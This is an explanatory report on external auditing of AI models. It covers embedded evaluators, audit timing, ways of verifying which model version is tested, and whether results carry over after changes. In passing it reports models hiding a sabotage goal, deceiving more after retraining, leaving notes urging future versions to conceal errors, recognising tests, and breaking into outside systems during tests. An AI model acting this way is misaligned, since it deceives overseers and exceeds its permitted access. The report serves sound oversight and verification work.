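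Apollo and OpenAI's 2025 study of training against covert actions gives the premise some support. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how the researchers implanted a hidden goal of sabotage in a model and then gave it safety training. The training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. An auditor who ran only ordinary tests on the final model could have missed the goal. But the adversarial prompts worked on the final model, so in this case an auditor who used them would not have needed the earlier checkpoints.

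The same study shows why an early assessment can't replace a late one. After a model had received safety training, the researchers trained it further purely for performance, and its deceptive actions increased again. An assessor who stopped after the safety training would have missed the increase.

While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI found this behaviour itself, but Apollo worries more about faults that are hard to observe and don't make the product worse, since a rushed development team has little reason to look for them.

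Assessing a training run exposes some of a developer's most valuable secrets. The developer can keep bulk data on its own computers and limit how much leaves them, but it can't stop an assessor from remembering a design trick that fits in a sentence. For a first trial, Apollo suggests using an old training run, or choosing two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the training data used between them. The second option would also suit an auditor who wants to know what a particular patch did. Apollo doesn't expect the assessment to delay releases, since it can happen alongside training.

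### Danger before release

An audit just before launch comes too late to prevent harm that the model causes earlier. METR warned of such harm in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does, and during that time the model could sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company. It could even misbehave during training.

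The argument became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote afterwards that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm in training or internal tests, Axios reported. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, and gives three general reasons for outsiders to work inside the company:

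1. Some of the most severe risks arise while the developer is using the model internally.
2. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.
3. Models increasingly recognise tests.

Apollo is right about the timing of the Hugging Face attack, but earlier access doesn't guarantee an earlier warning. OpenAI had full access to its own models and still did not prevent the attack. An outsider would have needed to notice a weakness that OpenAI's staff had missed, such as a gap in the test environment, and have enough influence to get it fixed.

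If the danger comes partly from the company, an auditor can assess the company itself. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than before each release. A developer can therefore keep patching during the audit, as long as the report states the period it covers.

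### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within the developer's organisation for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding evaluators, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised the evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that outsiders would assess models during training, but named no partners and set no terms.

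OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
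| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training | – |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*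 (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but objected that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this omission as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

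Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports specific criticisms from two other critics, along with OpenAI's reply. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, said embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

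The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without the company's approval. But the agreement gives Apollo most of what it asked for in July. It can query intermediate checkpoints and examine training data, rewards and records of the changes OpenAI made during training. This access covers all three kinds of training-run assessment, though only for the models and periods OpenAI has agreed to. The restrictions are a bigger obstacle to checking claims about the company, such as whether staff raised concerns that managers ignored, because the evidence for those is mostly in conversations.

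Anthropic named an evaluator two months before OpenAI did. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test models and safeguards through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe models during training, but many details were undecided. By early October, METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

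Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic is paying for its work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Constantin reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers.

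### When evaluators help with the repairs

An evaluator that advises on a repair and later assesses it is partly judging its own work. Accountants call this a self-review threat. The evaluator may be reluctant to report that its advice failed, and may overlook the same weakness twice.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s work with OpenAI is a mild example. OpenAI's engineers made the repairs, but AISI's findings guided them, and AISI then judged that the safeguards had improved. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: informing governments about risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. These purposes would conflict if AISI had to tell the government that months of joint work had achieved little.

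Apollo was more closely involved in the anti-scheming experiment, since it developed the training method with OpenAI and then helped test it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. The two organisations also checked whether test awareness explained part of the improvement, and found that covert actions increased when they removed signs of that awareness from the models' reasoning. They reported this unflattering result despite their conflict of interest, but readers shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's candour.

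The simplest remedy is to have one team help with repairs and another judge the result. The second team should preferably come from a different organisation, since colleagues may share methods and loyalties. However, few organisations have the necessary skills. AISI and CAISI found complex faults because they had spent months learning the systems, and a new team would start without that knowledge. The developer could save time by giving the second team documentation about the safeguards, while withholding the first team's opinion of them to avoid encouraging the new testers to agree.

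A final test on a frozen version helps even when the same evaluator has to do both jobs, because it produces a definite result that someone else can check. OpenAI has used both stages at least once, with o3. It says in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI describes the assessors as a group, so some of them may not have tested both.

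Evaluators can also disclose what they contributed. OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its method for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, and they recommended changes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company recorded which changes it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, so readers can see which parts of the method the reviewers influenced.

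Developers still control access and publication under all of these remedies. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it takes free access and usage credits from the companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators still have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary.

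Publication terms matter more in a rolling audit. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the outputs of unreleased models, including individual snapshots, are confidential, and assessors need OpenAI's approval to publish. If an assessor finds a serious fault in a checkpoint and OpenAI patches it before launch, the faulty version may never become public, and the assessor would then need permission to report the fault. Apollo's 2026 terms are better because they don't allow a finding to be removed merely for being unfavourable.

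### Which claims suit which arrangement

The right arrangement depends on what the auditor intends to report.

| Claim | Suitable arrangement | May the developer patch? |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do a particular dangerous task | Frozen snapshot, tested without safeguards | Only the safeguards, which are absent from the test |
| The developer has repaired the faults we reported | Rolling audit with regression tests | Yes, with each version labelled |
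| The safeguards stop 98% of dangerous requests | Frozen release candidate with its final configuration | No |
| Training did not encourage deception | Training-run assessment | Yes, with a log of every change |
| The company would notice if its models misbehaved internally | Embedded evaluation covering a stated period | Yes, after recording the system as it stood |

An embedded evaluation can assess a system as of a set date even when the system keeps changing. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring while OpenAI was expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two organisations assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and said they had not verified the later repairs.

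With only four or five days, an auditor usually can't both help repair a model and measure the result. If the developer has already tested the safeguards thoroughly, testing a fixed snapshot is the better use of the time, because the developer can't produce an independent failure rate itself. If the safeguards are new, finding faults will probably do more for users, and the auditor should report the faults without giving an overall failure rate.

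A serious fault in a product people are already using should override any freeze. CAISI could have asked OpenAI to leave ChatGPT Agent unchanged until CAISI finished its analysis, but users would have remained exposed to a working attack. OpenAI could instead patch the public version immediately and keep an isolated copy of the old one for CAISI to study. Patching is less urgent before release, because delaying the launch also protects users. If the final frozen test reveals a fault serious enough to repair, the developer has to end the freeze, and the repaired version has to go through a new frozen test.

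## How can an auditor verify which version it is testing?

An audit of a frozen model is useful only if the auditor has evidence that the developer froze it. The developer could supply the wrong checkpoint by mistake, change the service during the audit, or release a different model from the one it submitted. The auditor's access determines which of these problems it can rule out. If it has the model files, it can identify the weights exactly. If the developer cooperates but keeps the weights secret, the auditor can still check them, but this takes more work. If it has only an API, it can often tell that something has changed but can rarely tell what changed.

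### Checking the files

An auditor with the weights can compute their hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The auditor puts the hash in its report. Anyone who later obtains the released files can repeat the calculation, which usually takes minutes, and check whether the hashes match.

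A digital signature shows who issued the files. The developer lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key, and the auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. This would reveal whether someone had altered or replaced a file after signing, but not whether the developer had signed the wrong checkpoint by mistake.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that two services behave identically. The weights of Beaker, the chemistry assistant in the earlier example, would have had the same hash on all three days, even though its failure rate changed. Differences in hardware and serving software can also change a model's output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched off random word choice, sent 100 queries to services hosting two open models, and compared the answers with those from their own copies.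 The outputs never matched exactly.

Two files with different hashes may behave the same way. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash, and so does a single step of training, so an auditor can't use hashes to tell how much two versions differ.

The configuration therefore needs its own record. The developer can hash each layer separately, from the system prompt to the serving software, so that a mismatch shows which part changed. Beaker's filter settings would have had a new hash on Tuesday, and its list of tools would have had a new one on Wednesday. Some parts of a service are hard to record this way. A search engine returns different pages from day to day, and another company's filter may change without the developer knowing.

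### Commitments to hidden weights

A developer that won't share its weights can still publish their hash before testing starts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it commits the developer to one file, so the developer can't later claim that the auditor tested a different one. If there is a dispute, a trusted party such as a government inspector can hash the stored file and compare the result with the published hash. For a short text such as a system prompt, the developer should add a long random string before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess likely prompts and hash each one until one matched.

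Commitments take almost no effort, and they suit rolling audits because the developer can publish a new one with each patch. In METR's audit of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a series of dated hashes would have let readers check whether the checkpoint OpenAI called final was the one it released.

However, a commitment doesn't show that the committed model produced the answers. The developer could commit to one checkpoint and connect the auditor to another, by accident or on purpose. Ruling that out requires secure hardware or a mathematical proof.

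### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement of what software the enclave loaded, using a secret key controlled by the hardware vendor. This is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to tie an audit result to a particular model while the developer and the auditor keep their secrets from each other. Their protocol works as follows:

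1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key, with a signed statement that the key came from that software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer encrypts and uploads the model, and the auditor does the same with its test code and questions.
3. The enclave hashes everything it received, runs the tests and calculates one overall result.
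4. It publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. After release, users connect to another enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the log, and which signs every answer.

The final step is to check that the audited model is the one people use. Hashes and commitments can't confirm this for a model behind an API, because users never see the files.

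Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, using ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. They had to compress the weights to 4 bits each to fit them in memory. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave, compared with 202 for a less compressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. At those speeds, 400 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 18 hours in the enclave and 10 minutes on the GPU. Each token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave.

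Most of that overhead came from using ordinary processors. Nvidia's recent GPUs also have secure modes, and Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one of them, the H100. The secure mode reduced total output by 15% when the GPU handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. Model size was a larger obstacle, because the largest models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that these secure modes could not yet span several.

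One workaround is to audit a compressed copy, with a signed record that the copy came from the full model. But compression changes behaviour. The copy in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 58.9% for the version on the GPU, partly because more of its answers were in a form the test could not parse. An auditor using this method would know which file it had tested, but would still need a reason to think the result applies to the full model.

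Attestation also requires trust in the hardware vendor, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. The parties can run the same audit on hardware from different vendors and decide later which record to believe. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since a single broken enclave could leak the model or the questions. Attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave, so the signed record does not cover a filter that the developer applies to the answers on another server.

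### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer commits to its weights, answers the auditor's prompt, and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware vendor. South and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to the outputs of machine-learning models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) introduced ZkAudit, a protocol for audits that keep both the model and its data secret.

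Producing the proofs is very slow. In 2022, proving one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition network, took 41 minutes, according to *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). A 2024 system called zkLLM handles language models with 13 billion weights, and its proofs are only about 200 kilobytes each. But each proof still takes several minutes to generate, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which describes this as far too much computation for a busy service. At five minutes per answer, an audit of 400 answers would take 33 hours of computing. That might be acceptable for a single audit of a small model, but not for every answer the public receives.

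A check that takes less computation is possible if a trusted party holds a copy of the weights. Language models use random numbers to select each word, and software generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the provider shares the seed, the trusted party can rerun a sample of answers and see whether its copy produces nearly the same words. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such checks with tests that compare only the overall pattern of answers. The check must allow for small differences between machines. It also requires someone outside the company to hold the weights, which many developers would refuse to allow.

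### Version names and self-descriptions

An auditor with only API access can start by recording the version name that the service reports. *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends that every answer identify the version that generated it. This would catch many honest mistakes, such as a test script that calls last month's model. But the provider assigns the name, and the same study found signs that a dated snapshot had changed while its name stayed the same.

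Asking the model to identify itself works even less well. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually give their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were reliable. A system prompt telling the models that they were Llama, made by Meta, made their answers even less trustworthy. The auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on a label the provider can edit.

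### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin use a standard statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference model it trusts. For an open model, the reference can be the auditor's own copy. For a closed model, the auditor can save answers during the audit and compare them with answers from the public service after release.

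The test measures how alike the answers are, both within each set and between the two. The measure Gao and colleagues prefer counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference, and *q* and *q*′ are two from the API, the distance between the sources is

average match(*p*, *p*′) + average match(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average match(*p*, *q*).

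Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and one of each at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal, and the distance would be close to zero. (The published version also rescales the counts.)

To judge whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of at least 8, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. When the sources are actually the same, this rule wrongly reports a difference at most about 5% of the time.

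In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. More than half the time, it also detected a version of Llama-3 8B that had been briefly trained on computer code, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages. The test always distinguished models from different families, but it missed the difference between some pairs within the Llama family about a quarter of the time.

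Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that hosted Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven, or 35%, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues declare this interest and say the company learned of the research only when it was published.

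A provider can fail the test without swapping the model, for example by compressing the weights, changing a sampling setting or using different serving software. Cai and colleagues found that even reputable hosts could produce large distances for the same model, and that the test rarely caught compression in the smaller models they tried. An auditor comparing a private pre-release API with a public one also needs the two configurations to match, because an extra line in the public system prompt could make identical weights look different.

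### Cheap tests for continuous monitoring

An auditor can afford to compare whole answers once, but doing so every hour is expensive. Log-probabilities make the comparison much cheaper because they show the model's estimates directly, so the auditor doesn't have to infer them from many answers. In the method that Chauvin and colleagues call logprob tracking, the auditor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token back, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These numbers vary between requests, so the auditor averages several requests on each date, then takes the difference between the two dates' averages for each token. Random deals, used as before, show whether the typical difference is larger than chance would produce.

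The researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate an altered copy as more different from the original than an unaltered copy. Guessing would score 50%. Logprob tracking scored 91.5% and could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Gao's test scored 67%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with logprob tracking and $146 with Gao's test.

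Chauvin and colleagues then followed 189 commercial services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They flagged none of the 19 OpenAI services. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed. Two of the companies the researchers contacted did not answer, and two others, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

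Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large intermediary, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two first words are almost exactly equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, the model answers such a prompt sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that only one of the words still appears. The auditor finds these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that give different answers. It collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and each later check needs only three new answers per prompt.

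On altered copies of nine open models, this test scored 90% and cost $2.20 a year, while the best rival that used only text scored 88% and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 inexpensive commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights.

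The method found no suitable prompts on about a fifth of the services tested, and it doesn't work when the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses a similar restriction by using only the summaries of reasoning that some providers show.

For some audits, these tests detect the wrong changes. They can flag a routine software upgrade just as they would a new model. But they would probably miss a new filter that blocks only questions about weapons, because the answer to "x" would stay the same. A test of the API would also miss an edit to the system prompt of a separate product, as happened with Claude Code. It is best to run these tests alongside a few requests that should trigger each filter, and to treat a change in the results as a reason to repeat the safety tests.

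### Mixed traffic

A provider may replace the model for only some requests, for example by sending the overflow to a cheaper one at busy times. This is much harder to detect because most of the answers are genuine. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the genuine one, Gao's test detected the substitution about as often as it would have by chance.

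*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses a method called IRIS to estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute model. The auditor requests random digits or coin tosses, because each model's output deviates from randomness in its own way. Before contacting the suspect service, the auditor measures these deviations in the genuine model and likely substitutes, then calculates how many queries it needs. If 2% of the genuine model's strings, 42% of the substitute's and 14% of the suspect service's look odd, the estimated share of replaced requests is (14 − 2) / (42 − 2), or 30%.

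For pairs of commercial models whose behavior differed enough, IRIS detected a 30% replacement 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. When IRIS had already analyzed the substitute, its estimate of the share replaced was within four percentage points. But it flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their compression and low-level software differed, so an auditor can't infer deception from a detected difference alone.

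IRIS is designed to ignore changes to temperature or reasoning effort, on the grounds that a reseller charging by the token gains nothing from them. These changes can matter as much to a safety audit as a new model does. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines overridden settings as well as full and partial model substitution.

Model substitution happens, at least among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46% of such services failed an identity check, including one sold as GPT-5 that appeared to be a Chinese model with 9 billion weights. They also cite work showing that someone can train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's answers to these checks. A passed check is therefore weak evidence that a determined cheat has not swapped the model, though none of this shows that major developers deceive their auditors.

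### Providers that recognise the auditor

All of these API tests assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions, send them to the genuine model and send other users' requests to a cheaper one. The repeated letter "x" would be especially easy to spot. Auditors can make their requests harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and prompts that resemble normal use, but not before release, when they may be the only people with access to the API.

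A case outside language models shows that the worry is realistic. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. Meta tracked the words that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the platform look better to the regulators than it was, and Meta avoided the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

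Some researchers look for estimates that hold even if the provider changes its model after the audit. Godinot and colleagues instead study changes to the answers during the audit. They assume that a regulator can impose a procedure on a provider, and that the provider will falsify individual answers to pass without changing the model it uses. Their example is a system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loan approvals. The auditor measures the gap between two groups' approval rates and fails the system if the gap exceeds a limit.

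In an ordinary audit, cheating is easy. With 200 people in each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap. The protocol, called R²esPIR, makes this harder by hiding which answers count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider fills in a table with its model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a digest, which works like a commitment to the whole table.
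3. The auditor secretly chooses a random sample of cases and fetches only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted request, the provider's computer combines the request with the entire table, and the auditor decrypts the result to get one answer. The provider can't tell which one.
4. The auditor uses the digest to check that the table hasn't changed, then calculates the gap.

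The auditor also includes a few "canaries", cases for which it already knows the model's true answer, perhaps from the provider's public service. If the provider alters its answer to a canary, the auditor can detect the change by comparing it with the known answer.

Retrieval takes about a millisecond per lookup in a 128-kilobyte table and under four seconds in an 8-gigabyte table. Running the model on every candidate takes longer.

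### What R²esPIR guarantees

A provider that can't see the sample has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. With 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, hiding one percentage point takes ten changes instead of two. But a random sample from a set exactly at the limit would fail about half the time, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing has to reduce the gap further. Godinot and colleagues prove that a certain number of changes is enough to pass with a chosen probability. They then treat that number as the minimum, but their proof doesn't rule out passing just as reliably with fewer changes.

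The experiments used three datasets, covering credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, with seven combinations of dataset and protected group. In each, the provider wanted to hide half the gap and have an 80% chance of passing. The researchers trained real models but calculated the chance of detection from a formula rather than staging attacks. The table gives three of the results for an auditor with 50 canaries.

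| Dataset and groups compared | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection is rare in the hate-speech data because the gap is tiny and one group makes up only 8% of the cases, so the provider needs to change very few answers.

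The improvement depends on how cautious the provider is. In all seven cases, the safety margin in the theorem was larger than the permitted gap, so the researchers assumed that the provider would remove the gap completely. That takes twice as many changes as removing half of it, which accounts for most of the increase in detection. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could remove only half of the gap and would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit. R²esPIR still reliably stops a provider from falsifying only the answers the auditor will check.

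The protocol would be difficult to use for most audits of language models. The researchers tested it on decision-tree models that give yes-or-no answers, while a chatbot writes free text that varies between attempts. A red-teamer chooses each prompt in response to the last answer, so they can't list all the prompts in advance. The provider also sees all the candidates and could train the model on them. Before release, the auditor has no public service to get canaries from. The protocol would better suit audits that use a long, fixed list of questions with short answers, such as a bias audit of a hiring tool.

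### Methods and threats

The table compares how the methods handle silent updates and two other threats. In honest mislabelling, the developer supplies or names the wrong version by mistake. In deliberate substitution, the developer tries to mislead the auditor about which model is running.

| Method | Honest mislabelling | Silent update | Deliberate substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Detects it if the auditor can compare the released files | Detects it only if the auditor can hash the files in use | Misses it if the provider serves other files |
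| Commitment before testing | Detects it if a trusted party later checks the stored files | Misses it unless the developer commits again after each change | Misses it without proof of which model answered |
| Secure hardware | Detects it for everything inside the enclave | Detects it for everything inside the enclave | Detects it if the hardware is sound and users check the signatures |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Detect it for each proven answer | Detect changed weights for each proven answer | Detect it for each proven answer, but are too slow for large services |
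| Version names | Detect many simple mistakes | Detect it only if the provider changes the name | Miss it |
| Comparing answers or log-probabilities | Detects it if the auditor has reference answers | Often detects changed weights, but can miss filters and product prompts | Detects crude cases, but misses a provider that recognises the tests |
| IRIS | Detects a wrong model if its habits are distinctive | Detects a new model, but ignores changed settings | Can detect partial replacement, but a trained imitation may pass |
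| R²esPIR | Does not identify the version | Prevents changes to the recorded answers, not to the model | Prevents targeted falsification, but does not prove which model filled in the table |

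## Can a result carry over to a changed model without repeating the audit?

A result can sometimes carry over, but it isn't enough for the developer to show that the change was small. Developers usually argue, as OpenAI did with o1, that old results still apply because both versions share a base model and the training in between was minor. The EU's code of practice has a related rule for models that are "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

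### The premises of a carry-over argument

OpenAI's statement gives two facts about how it trained o1. The argument also needs the last four premises in the table to reach a conclusion about risk.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | The o1 case |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions have the same base model | Training records, or hashes of the saved weights | OpenAI says they do |
| The later training was small | A log of the data, training steps and rewards | OpenAI calls the improvements incremental |
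| It had no important side effects | Broad tests on both versions | OpenAI ran its ordinary safety tests on the released version |
| The intended changes don't affect the old results | A repeat of some of the dangerous-capability tests | Doubtful, because o1 often failed by misusing its tools |
| The old results were well below the danger threshold | A measured margin larger than any likely change | OpenAI rated some risks low and others medium |
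| The configuration is the same | A record of every layer | OpenAI also released o1 pro, which spends more computing power on each answer |

A developer can establish the first two premises from its own records, but the model's behaviour may have changed even if both are true. Both were true of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoints, which still behaved very differently.

The premise about intended changes is the weakest in the o1 case. METR had no information about the formats o1 had learned for using tools, and o1's scores rose significantly once METR began adapting its software to the model, according to the system card as quoted by Mowshowitz. Training o1 to follow formats better, as OpenAI later did, could raise its scores in the same way.

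A better defence for carrying over a result is that the model scored well below the threshold. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and weapons, and a low risk for hacking and autonomy. Roon, the OpenAI employee who answered critics, said these tests were meant more to certify that a model isn't dangerous than to measure its exact ability. On that view, an outdated score is acceptable if the changed model could not plausibly reach the next threshold. Mowshowitz, a strong critic, thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more areas but would have been surprised by a high one. He therefore accepted that there was some margin, though nobody had measured it.

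Suppose Tern, the coding model from the earlier example, completes 4% of a set of hacking tasks, and its developer treats 50% as dangerous. Training on formats would have to raise the score more than twelvefold to reach that level. If Tern had completed 45%, an ordinary improvement would be enough.

Whether a result carries over also depends on whether it shows the model succeeding or failing. If an auditor has seen a model build a working attack, a slightly retrained version can probably still do it, although it may refuse more often. If the auditor has only seen the model fail, a small improvement might turn some of those failures into successes. Developers mostly want to carry over the failures, because they support a release.

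### Comparing failure rates

The most direct evidence that a result carries over comes from testing both versions. The number of prompts needed depends on how large a change the auditor is willing to miss.

Suppose an auditor sends Quill, the writing assistant, 300 requests for blackmail letters, and it refuses them all. If Quill's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% for requests of this kind and that version of Quill. Once the developer patches Quill, the 300 results put no limit on the new version's failure rate unless the carry-over premises hold. A retest of 50 prompts with no failures would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 6%.

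Finding no statistically significant difference between the two versions is poor evidence that they are the same, because a small test can easily miss a large difference. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the patched model is not unacceptably worse. The auditor first sets a margin, which is how much worse the model may be, and then clears the patch only if the results would be unlikely for a model that was worse by at least that much.

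For example, suppose Quill writes fake reviews in response to 5% of requests, and the auditor would accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a patch that made Quill 2 points worse, and an 80% chance of clearing one that changed nothing. The number of prompts needed for each version is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470.

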